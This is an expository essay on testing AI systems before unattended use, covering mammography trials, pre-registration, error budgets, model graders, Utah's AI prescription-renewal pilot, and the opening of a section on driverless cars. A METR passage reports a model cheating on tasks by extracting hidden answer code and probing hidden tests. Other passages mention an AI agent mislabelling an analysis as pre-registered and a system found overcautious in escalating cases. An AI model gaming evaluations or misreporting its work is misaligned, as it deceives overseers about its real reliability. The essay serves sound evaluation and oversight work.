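Breast screening has produced some of the largest non-inferiority trials of AI. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, which takes a lot of skilled time even though most mammograms are normal. MASAI, a Swedish trial, compared this practice with AI-supported reading. Its main result appeared in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other and excluded 19 from the analysis.

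The AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, one radiologist then read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. This rate is a good measure of what screening missed because it doesn't depend on either group of readers being right.

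Gommers and colleagues set a relative margin of 20%, so the rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its margin. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) also reports a sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening found) of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

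The 20% relative margin allowed only 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, whereas a one-point margin like the refund desk's would have allowed ten. At the refund desk, 20% of the staff's error rate is 0.4 points, and a test with that margin would need about 19,200 claims per side.

MASAI supports replacing one of two radiologists on low-risk scans, but not both, because a radiologist still read every scan. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, came closer to unattended operation. Under its AI strategy, scans that the software rated as low risk counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, explains in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that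 the investigators evaluated each woman's scan under both strategies, the same paired design that would save the retailer claims.

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading (15.2% more, 95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But it also recalled 5.5% of women for further tests, compared with 4.8% (14.8% more, interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and the recall rate failed the non-inferiority test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate passed, which contradicts the trial's abstract. In all, the AI strategy found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women.

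Whether that exchange is worthwhile is a medical judgement, and a single combined error rate would have hidden the exchange. The refund desk faces the same kind of choice between paying false claims and refusing honest ones, so it may need a separate margin for each type of error.

AITIC is the more relevant trial for unattended operation, but its higher detection rate doesn't show that it was safe to leave some scans unread. The rate combines scans that no radiologist read under the AI strategy with scans that radiologists read with AI support. If the software had cleared 10 women whose cancers were found by standard reading, while AI support revealed 41 other cancers, the total would still have risen by 31. A hospital that wants to stop reading low-risk scans needs to know how many cancers were missed in that group, and needs a separate margin for that number.

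In AITIC, radiologists read every scan under the standard strategy, so they could still find a cancer that the software had dismissed. Women would lose this protection in unattended use. Cancers that both strategies missed would be found only later, as interval cancers, the outcome MASAI measured. Allegretto reports that the investigators called for more work on the legal and safety questions before hospitals exclude low-risk scans from human reading.

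## What has to be fixed before the results are seen?

Suppose the refund system takes the test with a one-point margin and 3,080 claims per side. The staff get 62 wrong, so the system passes with 70 errors or fewer, and it makes 80. The retailer could still turn this into a pass without falsifying any data. It could:

- widen the margin to 1.5 points, since the upper end of the interval is 1.33
- drop ten of the system's errors because the policy was unclear, while keeping all of the staff's
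- rerun the 80 claims and keep the better answer, which is enough if ten come out right the second time
- count ten errors as successes because a clerk corrected them before the customers noticed
- report a different outcome, such as complaints, on which the system did better
- keep adding claims and stop as soon as the result is a pass

Some of these changes can be reasonable, since policies have gaps and some runs fail only because a server went down. But if the system had made 65 errors, nobody would have looked for unclear claims. Pre-registration requires the retailer to put in a dated record how it will treat such claims, before it knows which treatment would help.

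In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model, instructions, questions and treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have published any of these findings by reporting only the versions that supported it.

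### Looking at the results early

Stopping the test as soon as the results look good makes a system that should fail more likely to pass, even if every claim in the count is genuine. Suppose a system is worse than the staff by exactly the margin, and the test gives it a 5% chance of passing. If the retailer checks the results after each fifth of the claims and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to about 13%. With ten checks, it rises to about 17%. Under the refund desk's stricter test, the chance would rise from 2.5% to about 7% with five checks.

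The retailer can check the results early if it plans the checks in advance. With five evenly spaced checks, using 2.41 instead of 1.96 in the formula for the interval brings the overall chance of a false pass back to 2.5%. Alternatively, it can plan to stop early only if the system is failing, which needs no correction because it gives a bad system no extra chance to pass.

Choosing among outcomes has a similar effect. If the retailer measures five unrelated outcomes, and an unacceptable system has a 5% chance of passing on each, the system has a 23% chance of passing on at least one (1 − 0.95⁵).

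### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different 50% time horizons from one set of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The model had often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

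| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This can understate the model's abilities, because it might have been able to do the task as set. Counting cheating as success can overstate them, because finding an answer key takes different skills from doing the work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

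METR considered none of the three figures robust. They depended heavily on which cheating attempts its reviewers detected and how they scored them, and the model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. METR also thought the wording of prompts and tasks could affect how often a model cheats. The two larger figures are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR does not trust its tasks, and the interval for the smallest figure also crosses that limit. METR instead used the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

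METR already had a standard rule, so nobody could choose 270 hours after the fact and present it as the normal result, but having the rule did not make 11.3 hours a good measurement.

The retailer has an easier choice because it wants to know what the system will do unattended, not what it might be capable of. If the system closes a difficult claim by recording that the customer withdrew it, the claim counts as a failure, whatever the correct decision would have been.

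### A plan for the refund desk

Before testing, the retailer could register the following plan.

| Item | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| System | The supplier's exact model version, the full instructions, the connected tools, the bank-account check, and the limits on time and steps |
| Development | Twelve versions of the instructions, tried on 400 claims that are not in the test |
| Operating domain | Claims in English on card purchases, under the current refund policy; people handle the rest |
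| Cases | Last year's claims in random order, with the staff's decisions and later notes removed, until the system has decided 23,718 itself |
| Ordinary failure | A wrong amount, an approval or refusal that the policy does not justify, or no decision within the time limit |
| Serious failure | Money or personal data sent to the wrong person |
| Human baseline | The decisions that customers received from staff on the first 3,080 of the same claims |
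| Grading | Auditors check both sets of 3,080 decisions without knowing who made them, and check all 23,718 system decisions for serious failures |
| Margin and limit | Ordinary failures: the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference is below 1 point. Serious failures: at most one |
| Stopping | One analysis at the end; a second serious failure ends the test early as a fail |
| Retries | The retailer reruns a claim only if the test equipment breaks before the system decides, and keeps a log of both runs |
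| Escalations | They do not count as errors, but the system fails if it escalates more than 10% of claims; if a clerk steps in unasked, the claim is a failure |
| Cheating | It counts as a failure even if the decision was right; reviewers read every suspicious log and 300 others chosen at random |

The retailer also records what it will do after each result:

- If the system passes on both kinds of failure, it decides claims in its domain without approval.
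- If it passes only on ordinary failures, a clerk checks the recipient before any money or data goes out.
- If it passes only on serious failures, clerks keep approving its decisions.
- If it fails on both, the retailer withdraws it.
- After any fail, the retailer may repair the system and test it once more, on new claims.

The retest matters because good systems sometimes fail the test. A system that matches the staff on ordinary errors and misdirects only 1 payment in 50,000 would pass both parts about three times in four (0.80 × 0.92). A retest raises that to about 93%. It also raises the chance that a system one point worse than the staff passes the part on ordinary errors, from 2.5% to about 4.9%. If the retailer allowed unlimited retests, even a bad system would eventually pass.

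The system and the staff decide the same 3,080 claims because the system may escalate the hardest ones. If the retailer compared the system's record on the remaining claims with the staff's record on all claims, the system would look better simply because it had escalated the difficult ones.

The development entry follows a recommendation by Vaccaro. Trying several versions of the instructions is normal, but the version that did best on the trial claims may have been partly lucky. METR similarly uses a small development set to choose its agent software before running it on a larger test set.

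Retries need a rule because equipment breaks, and METR often has to restart runs. A good rule treats failed and successful cases alike. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, a length limit cut off a model's answers, and the researchers could read only 3 of 439. They kept those results, raised the limit and asked all 439 questions again with the same wording and thresholds. Repeating only the questions with unwelcome answers would have biased the result.

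*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reports on whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to commit to an interpretation of their results as well as a method. Without such a commitment, a developer could explain away almost any result. The developer has to state what results would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether it registered this publicly or with a credible third party. In the paper's invented example, the developer agrees to raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by 30 percentage points.

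### When the supplier updates the model

The plan applies to one version of the system. If the supplier changes the model halfway through the test, the results come from two different versions, and the retailer should report the test as incomplete and start again on new claims. The retailer may not notice the change, because a provider can alter a model's behaviour without changing its name. Vaccaro therefore recommends recording access dates and keeping complete logs. If the supplier can't keep a version unchanged throughout a test, the retailer can't attribute the result to any version.

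Makers of AI medical devices face a similar problem after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a maker include a plan for future changes in its original application. The plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that the methods part includes acceptance criteria set in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without applying again. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), warns that the maker must follow the plan exactly, and that any deviation or change outside its scope still needs a new submission.

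The retailer could write a similar plan covering newer versions of the same supplier's model and reworded instructions. While the old version stays in service, each new version would have to pass the registered test, in which its decisions on claims it hasn't seen are compared with those of the original staff. The assessment of effects might include the risk that a more confident model escalates too few claims. Accepting claims from a new country, removing the bank-account check or widening the margin would fall outside the plan and require a new registration.

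Hou and colleagues automated a version of this process for the model that makes small decisions for their biology agent. A retrained model replaces the old one only if it is more accurate than its predecessor and three simple alternatives, one of which always gives the most common answer. An audit found that the first version of these rules could have accepted a model that had learned little more than which answers were common. The researchers corrected the rules before using them on any real candidate. The retailer can similarly check its own criteria by confirming that software that approves every claim would fail them.

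### How often people follow their plans

Clinical trials have the longest record of registration, and researchers often depart from their registered plans. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review, collected studies comparing the main outcome in the registry with the one in the published article. In the median study, the two differed in 31% of trials.

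*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 trials and found that 170 had no registration, had registered only after the study was complete, or had not registered a clear main outcome. Of the other 389, 130 (33%) had changed a main outcome by publication. These changes don't prove that anyone was manipulating the results. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched their main outcome. The switch favoured statistically significant results in six of the 16 trials where the reviewers could judge its effect. None of the 23 articles mentioned the change, so a reader would have had to check the registry to find it. *RegCheck* (2026) argues that peer reviewers, who are already overburdened, are unlikely to do this.

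Registered AI evaluations are newer, and the available examples come mostly from researchers who reported their own departures from their plans, so they can't show how common departures are. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether language models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing its registered methods with those actually used. The researchers had planned a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. They also never ran a registered check of the structured evaluation scores against physicians' judgements. Readers can discount the affected results because the table discloses these gaps.

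*HESP* (2026), a study of AI agents that sort security alerts, fixed each part of its plan before running that part. It recorded hashes of the software and data, short codes that change if anyone edits a file, and reported the predictions that failed along with those that succeeded. Hou and colleagues also wrote down their main hypothesis beforehand, that their controller would cut costs on at least four of five benchmarks without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. No version met this standard. They labelled protocolqa2 exploratory because they had added it after writing the hypotheses, so its passing result counts for less than a planned one.

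The date on a plan is useful only if someone can verify it. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent carried out the research under a person's direction. One document described an analysis as registered in advance when its result was already a day old. The author withdrew the document and disclosed the error. An independent party should hold the retailer's plan so that the date doesn't depend on the retailer's word.

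### Is registration too slow for AI?

Most of the time needed to register and complete a test goes on testing. Developers may object that a newer model will be available by the time both are done, but skipping registration would not remove most of that delay. METR's time-horizon evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and auditing thousands of refund decisions would take the same time with or without a registered plan. For the next model, the retailer can reuse nearly everything in the plan except the version, the development history and the random selection of claims. If a model will be replaced before the retailer can finish testing it, the retailer will have too little evidence to run it unattended, whether or not it registered a plan.

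Another objection, from Horton and colleagues as quoted by Vaccaro, is that registration restrains researchers whose experiments are expensive but has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report only one. Vaccaro's argument is stronger when the result will decide whether staff leave. Someone who is only exploring what a model can do doesn't need to register, as long as they describe the results as exploratory.

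A registered plan can also change as the work proceeds. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when AI agents stop searching, added amendments to its plan and froze each one before the runs it covered. It discloses that one amendment was written after an earlier prediction failed. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a pilot of 120 runs with another company's agent produced none of the failures under study, so the researchers followed their stopping rule and dropped that agent. This saved work, but they acknowledged that it left their findings unconfirmed on an independent model.

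Registration cannot repair a bad set of cases. If last year's archive contains few disputed claims, the retailer can follow its plan perfectly and still learn little about disputes.

Registration also can't help if the developer has already fitted the system to the test. Hou and colleagues gave their biology agent conventions taken from the published scoring code of seqqa2, a benchmark of questions about genetic sequences. On questions they had held back during development, the agent scored 90.8% with the conventions and 77.4% without them. They disclosed this, but a laboratory with different conventions shouldn't expect the same gain. A registered test on those questions would have given the same high score.

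The retailer can reduce this risk by never giving its archive to the supplier, even as examples for improving the system. If the supplier has already seen the archive, the retailer needs claims that arrived after the supplier finished the model. At 10,000 claims a month, collecting 23,718 would take about two and a half months, and longer if the system escalates some. The shorter test, which allows no serious failures, would take about a month less, but good systems would fail it more often.

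## How are failures counted and acted on once staff are withdrawn?

After the test, the refund system goes on making mistakes for as long as it runs, and the clerks who might have noticed them have left. The retailer has to decide how many it will tolerate before it steps in. Google's reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running, use an error budget for this. They set a target for the share of requests a service must handle correctly, and the failures that the target leaves room for are the budget. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the same formula to the decisions of AI agents:

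B = (1 − target) × *N*,

where *N* is the number of decisions in the period. The 2.5% limit on wrong decisions gave the retailer a budget of 250 a month. If it later tightens its target to 99% correct, the budget falls to (1 − 0.99) × 10,000, or 100.

Under Google's rule, engineers may keep changing a service until its budget is used up. After that, they make only urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. This works well where new releases cause many of the failures. At the refund desk, a freeze would rule out new model versions, reworded instructions and extra kinds of claim. But if the errors come from changes in customers' behaviour, freezing the software won't help, so the retailer also needs a way to take work back from the system.

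The number of errors varies from month to month by chance. A system whose true error rate is exactly 1% will make more than 100 errors in nearly half of all months, while one with a rate of 0.8% will do so in just over 1% of months. The retailer therefore needs a system whose true error rate is comfortably below the target. The retailer should also count errors over a rolling 30 days, because a calendar-month count would reset to zero on the 1st even if the previous week had gone badly. And it needn't wait for the hundredth error before acting, since 60 errors in six days is a pace of 300 a month.

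### Dividing a budget among steps

An agent may take 50 steps to do a long job, such as closing a month's accounts. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds 95.1% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). To reach 99% overall, each step has to succeed 99.98% of the time (the fiftieth root of 0.99), which is about one failure in 5,000 steps.

Whether failures are independent matters less here than it does for backup systems. The overall success rate would range from 95.0%, if no job failed at more than one step, to 99.9%, if the same few jobs failed at every step. Adding up the steps' failure rates therefore gives an upper limit on the overall failure rate, however the failures cluster.

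The retailer can use this to split its 100 errors unevenly. It might allow 20 for reading the claim, 10 for finding the order, 50 for applying the policy, 10 for working out the amount and 10 for making the payment. If a later check catches four in five policy errors, the policy step can produce 250 errors and still leave only 50 uncaught.

Errors can also spread from one case to the next. If the system wrongly records that a customer has already returned a kettle, it may also mishandle her next claim. Telukunta and colleagues define *k* as the average number of further errors that each error triggers, and want *k* to stay below 1 even under the heaviest load. When *k* is 0.5, each original error results in an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two errors including itself, so a budget of 100 errors has room for only 50 original ones.

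### Tying autonomy to the budget

In Google's rule, the budget controls how fast engineers may change a service. Telukunta and colleagues propose that it should also control how much an AI agent may do alone. They count invented actions, policy breaches, overstepped permissions and cost overruns against the budget along with ordinary failures, and set

*a* = *g*(remaining budget),

where *a* is the agent's level of autonomy and *g* is any function that never falls as the remaining budget rises. The agent gains scope while the budget is healthy, moves back towards human review as it runs down, and gains nothing further once it is gone. The formula leaves the choice of *g* to the operator. The refund desk might use these steps:

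| Errors in the last 30 days | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 70 | Decide every claim in its domain, while the retailer tests wider use |
| 71 to 100 | Decide every claim, with no changes except repairs |
| 101 to 200 | Decide simple claims, while clerks take disputed ones |
| Over 200 | Draft decisions for clerks to approve |

Suppose the system makes 200 errors in a month, 110 of them on 1,000 disputed claims. If clerks handled those claims instead, the system would make 90 errors on the remaining 9,000, or 1%.

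The measures in the lower rows of the table require staff. Each clerk used to decide 1,000 claims a month, so handling the disputed claims would occupy one clerk, and approving every decision could take most of the original ten. A retailer that has dismissed them all can't apply its own rule. Telukunta and colleagues similarly require an organisation to show that its supervisors, with whatever sorting and summarising tools they have, can keep up with the agents at the busiest moment. They treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy.

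These proposals are designs with little field evidence behind them. The three studies in *The CASE Framework* classify documented failures, available tools and public deployments, so they don't show whether a budget reduces harm. *The CASE Framework* also reports that its authors have run the mechanisms in large companies, which suggests that the approach is workable but doesn't show that it is effective. The paper places all 35 deployments it scored in the lowest band of its maturity scale. If that scoring is fair, few organisations could supply field evidence yet. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes an "autonomy budget" for software agents and lists it among ideas that still need validation.

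### Failures that should stop the system

A budget works poorly for misdirected payments, which have their own severity class and a limit of two a month. A system that averages exactly two a month will misdirect three or more in about 32% of months, while one that averages four will stay within the budget in about 24% of months. The monthly count is too small to tell the two systems apart. A budget also encourages people to treat unspent failures as permission, and nobody should feel entitled to send another customer's bank details to a stranger because the month's limit has not been reached.

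A severe failure may also have a cause that will repeat within minutes, such as a trick that a fraudster has just discovered. The retailer is better off with a stop rule that, after one confirmed misdirected payment, halts all payments of that kind until someone has found the cause. Other refunds can continue. A system at the limit would trigger the rule about twice a month, which might make the desk unworkable. One that misdirects 1 payment in 50,000 would trigger it once every five months.

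A skipped identity check, for example, should also trigger the rule, even before any harm occurs. Another warning sign is a rise in the number of proposals that the bank-account check blocks. It blocks about 50 a month, so a rise to 100 would be obvious within weeks, whereas a doubling of the wrong payments that get through might take many months to detect.

When no staff are on duty, software has to apply the rule. Telukunta and colleagues list controls that include a circuit breaker, which shuts down and isolates an agent that breaks a fixed constraint, and alerts sent straight to the responsible executive. They also recommend practising a shutdown with the off switch every quarter and recording how long it takes.

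### The errors nobody sees

Budgets and stop rules depend on someone finding the failures. Suppose the system makes 100 errors in a month, of which 60 cost customers money and 40 pay them too much. If half of the customers who lost money complain and none of those who gained do, the retailer will record 30 errors and believe it has 70 left in its budget.

A random audit of finished cases avoids this bias, but it is imprecise. If auditors recheck 1,000 of the month's 10,000 cases and find eight ordinary errors, the best estimate for the whole month is 80, with a 95% interval from about 35 to 160. The retailer can't tell whether it has exceeded its budget of 100. Pooling three such months would narrow the interval to about 50 to 120 errors a month.

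The audit is much weaker at detecting serious errors. If the auditors find none in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/*n* rule, or about 30 a month among the 10,000 cases, when the limit is two. An audit of one case in ten has a 90% chance of missing any given misdirected payment, so if there were 28, it would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). To rule out three or more with the same confidence, the auditors would have to check about 6,300 cases and find no serious errors.

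The retailer can instead run a simple program that compares every payment with the card used for the purchase. This covers all 10,000 cases cheaply, but it won't detect an email that sent one customer's address to another. To find errors like that, the retailer could audit all 500 cases in which the system sent out documents, and 500 of the other 9,500. Each error found in the second group then stands for 19. If the auditors found five errors in the first group and two in the second, the estimate for the month would be 5 + 2 × 19, or 43. Without the weighting, seven errors in 1,000 audited cases would give an estimate of 70.

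### When one model grades another

The retailer could also have a second AI model grade every decision, which would remove the sampling problem. But the grader may share the first model's misunderstandings, and agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Bhati asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes software and another approves it, and the same question applies to refunds.

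Suppose 40 of the system's 100 errors come from reading "unopened" in the refund policy as "unused", and the grader reads it the same way. If the grader catches 90% of the other 60 errors and none of these 40, it will report 54. Planting known errors among the cases may not expose the problem, because the people who plant them will choose mistakes they have already thought of. They might measure a catch rate of 90% and conclude from the 54 reported errors that there were only 60.

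Human auditors can correct the estimate if they work without seeing the grader's verdicts. If they find ten errors in a random 1,000 cases, and the grader flagged only five of those, the grader is catching about half. The 54 errors it caught would then imply about 108 in the month. An estimate based on ten errors is rough, but it is much closer to the truth than 60.

Using a different model as the grader should help, and Telukunta and colleagues recommend either different underlying models for critical work or proof that the failures are independent. Proof matters because two different models can misread the same ambiguous sentence. Bhati prefers to combine different kinds of evidence, and describes how Meta filtered tests that a language model had written for its software. Of the tests generated for Instagram, 75% could run, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that earlier tests had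 missed. Ordinary software can check all three results without a model's judgment. At the refund desk, it can confirm that the order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the price, but only people who know the policy can check whether the customer deserved the refund.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying a phased withdrawal of staff from prescription renewals, where mistakes can injure people. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved program of its kind in the country.

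A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software checks a national database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If its guidelines allow, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The software may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company charges $4 per renewal.

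Utah law would normally forbid this, but the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the relevant rules while Doctronic keeps to its agreement with the state. Patients keep their right to sue. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

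The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the signed agreement, physicians will check the first 250 patients, a phrase that appears twice in the text, with no separate count for any drug class. Becker's Hospital Review, summarising a Politico article, instead reported that they would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class. That would require at least 2,250 checks, since the approved list has at least nine classes. Under the agreement, if one patient in 20 takes a blood thinner, physicians will check about a dozen of those patients before the AI starts renewing blood thinners on its own. Mistakes with the listed drugs,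 which range from vitamin D to blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, don't all do the same harm.

The pilot moves from one phase to the next based only on the number of patients. The agreement lists "benchmarks", such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no value that Doctronic must reach and no result that would send the pilot back to an earlier phase. The state can demand a plan to correct a breach. It can also end the agreement at any time for any reason, but it has no rule for when to do so.

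A later Utah agreement does set pass marks for Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a comparison by the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

Like any small audit, the third phase's review can miss harmful renewals. If physicians check 10% of a month's renewals and find no harmful ones, there could still be about 28, however many renewals the company handles. With a 5% sample, there could be about 58. The agreement also requires an AI model to review every patient interaction, but that model may miss the same errors as the system. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm of which it "becomes aware", but it may not hear about a bad reaction if the patient calls their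 own doctor instead.

### From 99.2% to 91%

Doctronic supported its application with a company study of 500 online urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Those patients had new complaints, so the results provide little evidence that the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days. The match rates also measure agreement with one clinician, who may have been wrong.

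The first five months of the pilot gave results for actual renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

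| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, physician wants more information | 65 |
| AI passes the case on, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI passes the case on, physician finds this overcautious | 87 |

When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the first physician's 91% approval rate, because it skipped the renewals that the first had accepted. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, more than 99% of renewals would have at least one approval. The 97% therefore shows that physicians disagree, but it can't show that the AI was right.

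Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the first pass mark in the Legion agreement if the state measured agreement the same way. A request for more information isn't necessarily an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that no disagreement reported in the first three months carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But without the physicians, all 65 of those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy, including about 22 that neither physician accepted.

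The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician reading its notes would probably not learn of it either. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but this finding has the same limitation.

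The state also reported no serious safety incidents in the first three months, but a physician had authorised every renewal, so the record isn't evidence of how the AI would perform alone. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

### Critics and the state's changes

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was a fair defence of the first phase, but the board's concern applies mainly to later phases.

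The American College of Physicians (2026) had similar concerns and asked the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, where a clinician has to judge whether the drug is causing it.

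Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the process they replace. Delays in that process can also leave people without medicine. This is the best argument for the pilot, but it needs a human baseline, and none of the results so far include the rate at which ordinary renewals in Utah go wrong. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, has nevertheless called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

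In *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies but doesn't specify who would be liable, and it protects the physician named on a prescription from action by the licensing division for relying on the AI. Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor significantly changes a system after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

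Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after it was found to be overcautious, and his co-founder hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs to the list. Either change would make the results from the first 250 patients weaker evidence of how the system performs. If it passes fewer cases to physicians, it may also make more mistakes in the cases it handles itself.

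The state has responded to some of the criticism. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The state's slides for the licensing board include better health-record requirements, clearer terms on liability and the removal of a drug from the list. They also name Mello as a member of the state's advisory group on healthcare AI.

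Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. The state had begun an independent review to validate the data Doctronic reports, but it does not seem to have published a result by early November 2026. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October unless the state granted the one extension the agreement allows. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the program and dropped two drugs.

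Utah has approved more pilots on tighter terms. August AI, which will also renew prescriptions, needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients won't be enough on its own. At Nolla, whose software prescribes acne creams, a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. But even an independent physician can judge only what is in the file. The state's reviewers would have to question a random sample of Doctronic's patients to find out what its software fails to ask.

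## What does “safer than a human driver” establish?

Nobody has measured how often ordinary prescription renewals in Utah go wrong, so the state can't yet tell whether the AI does better. Driving has a far better human baseline because police have recorded crashes for decades. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes its mileage and crashes. Driverless taxis therefore have the longest public record of unattended operation that anyone can compare with people doing the same work.

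The usual test is positive risk balance, which here means less total harm than human drivers cause. It comes from an ethics commission that reported to the German transport ministry in 2017. The commission's rules, described in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), require more than a lower total. The second rule allows licensing only if a system promises at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The third accepts the risks that technology can't remove, as long as the balance is positive. The ninth rejects trading one life against another in an unavoidable crash, and forbids a vehicle to shift harm onto people who don't benefit from the automation.

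### Waymo's record

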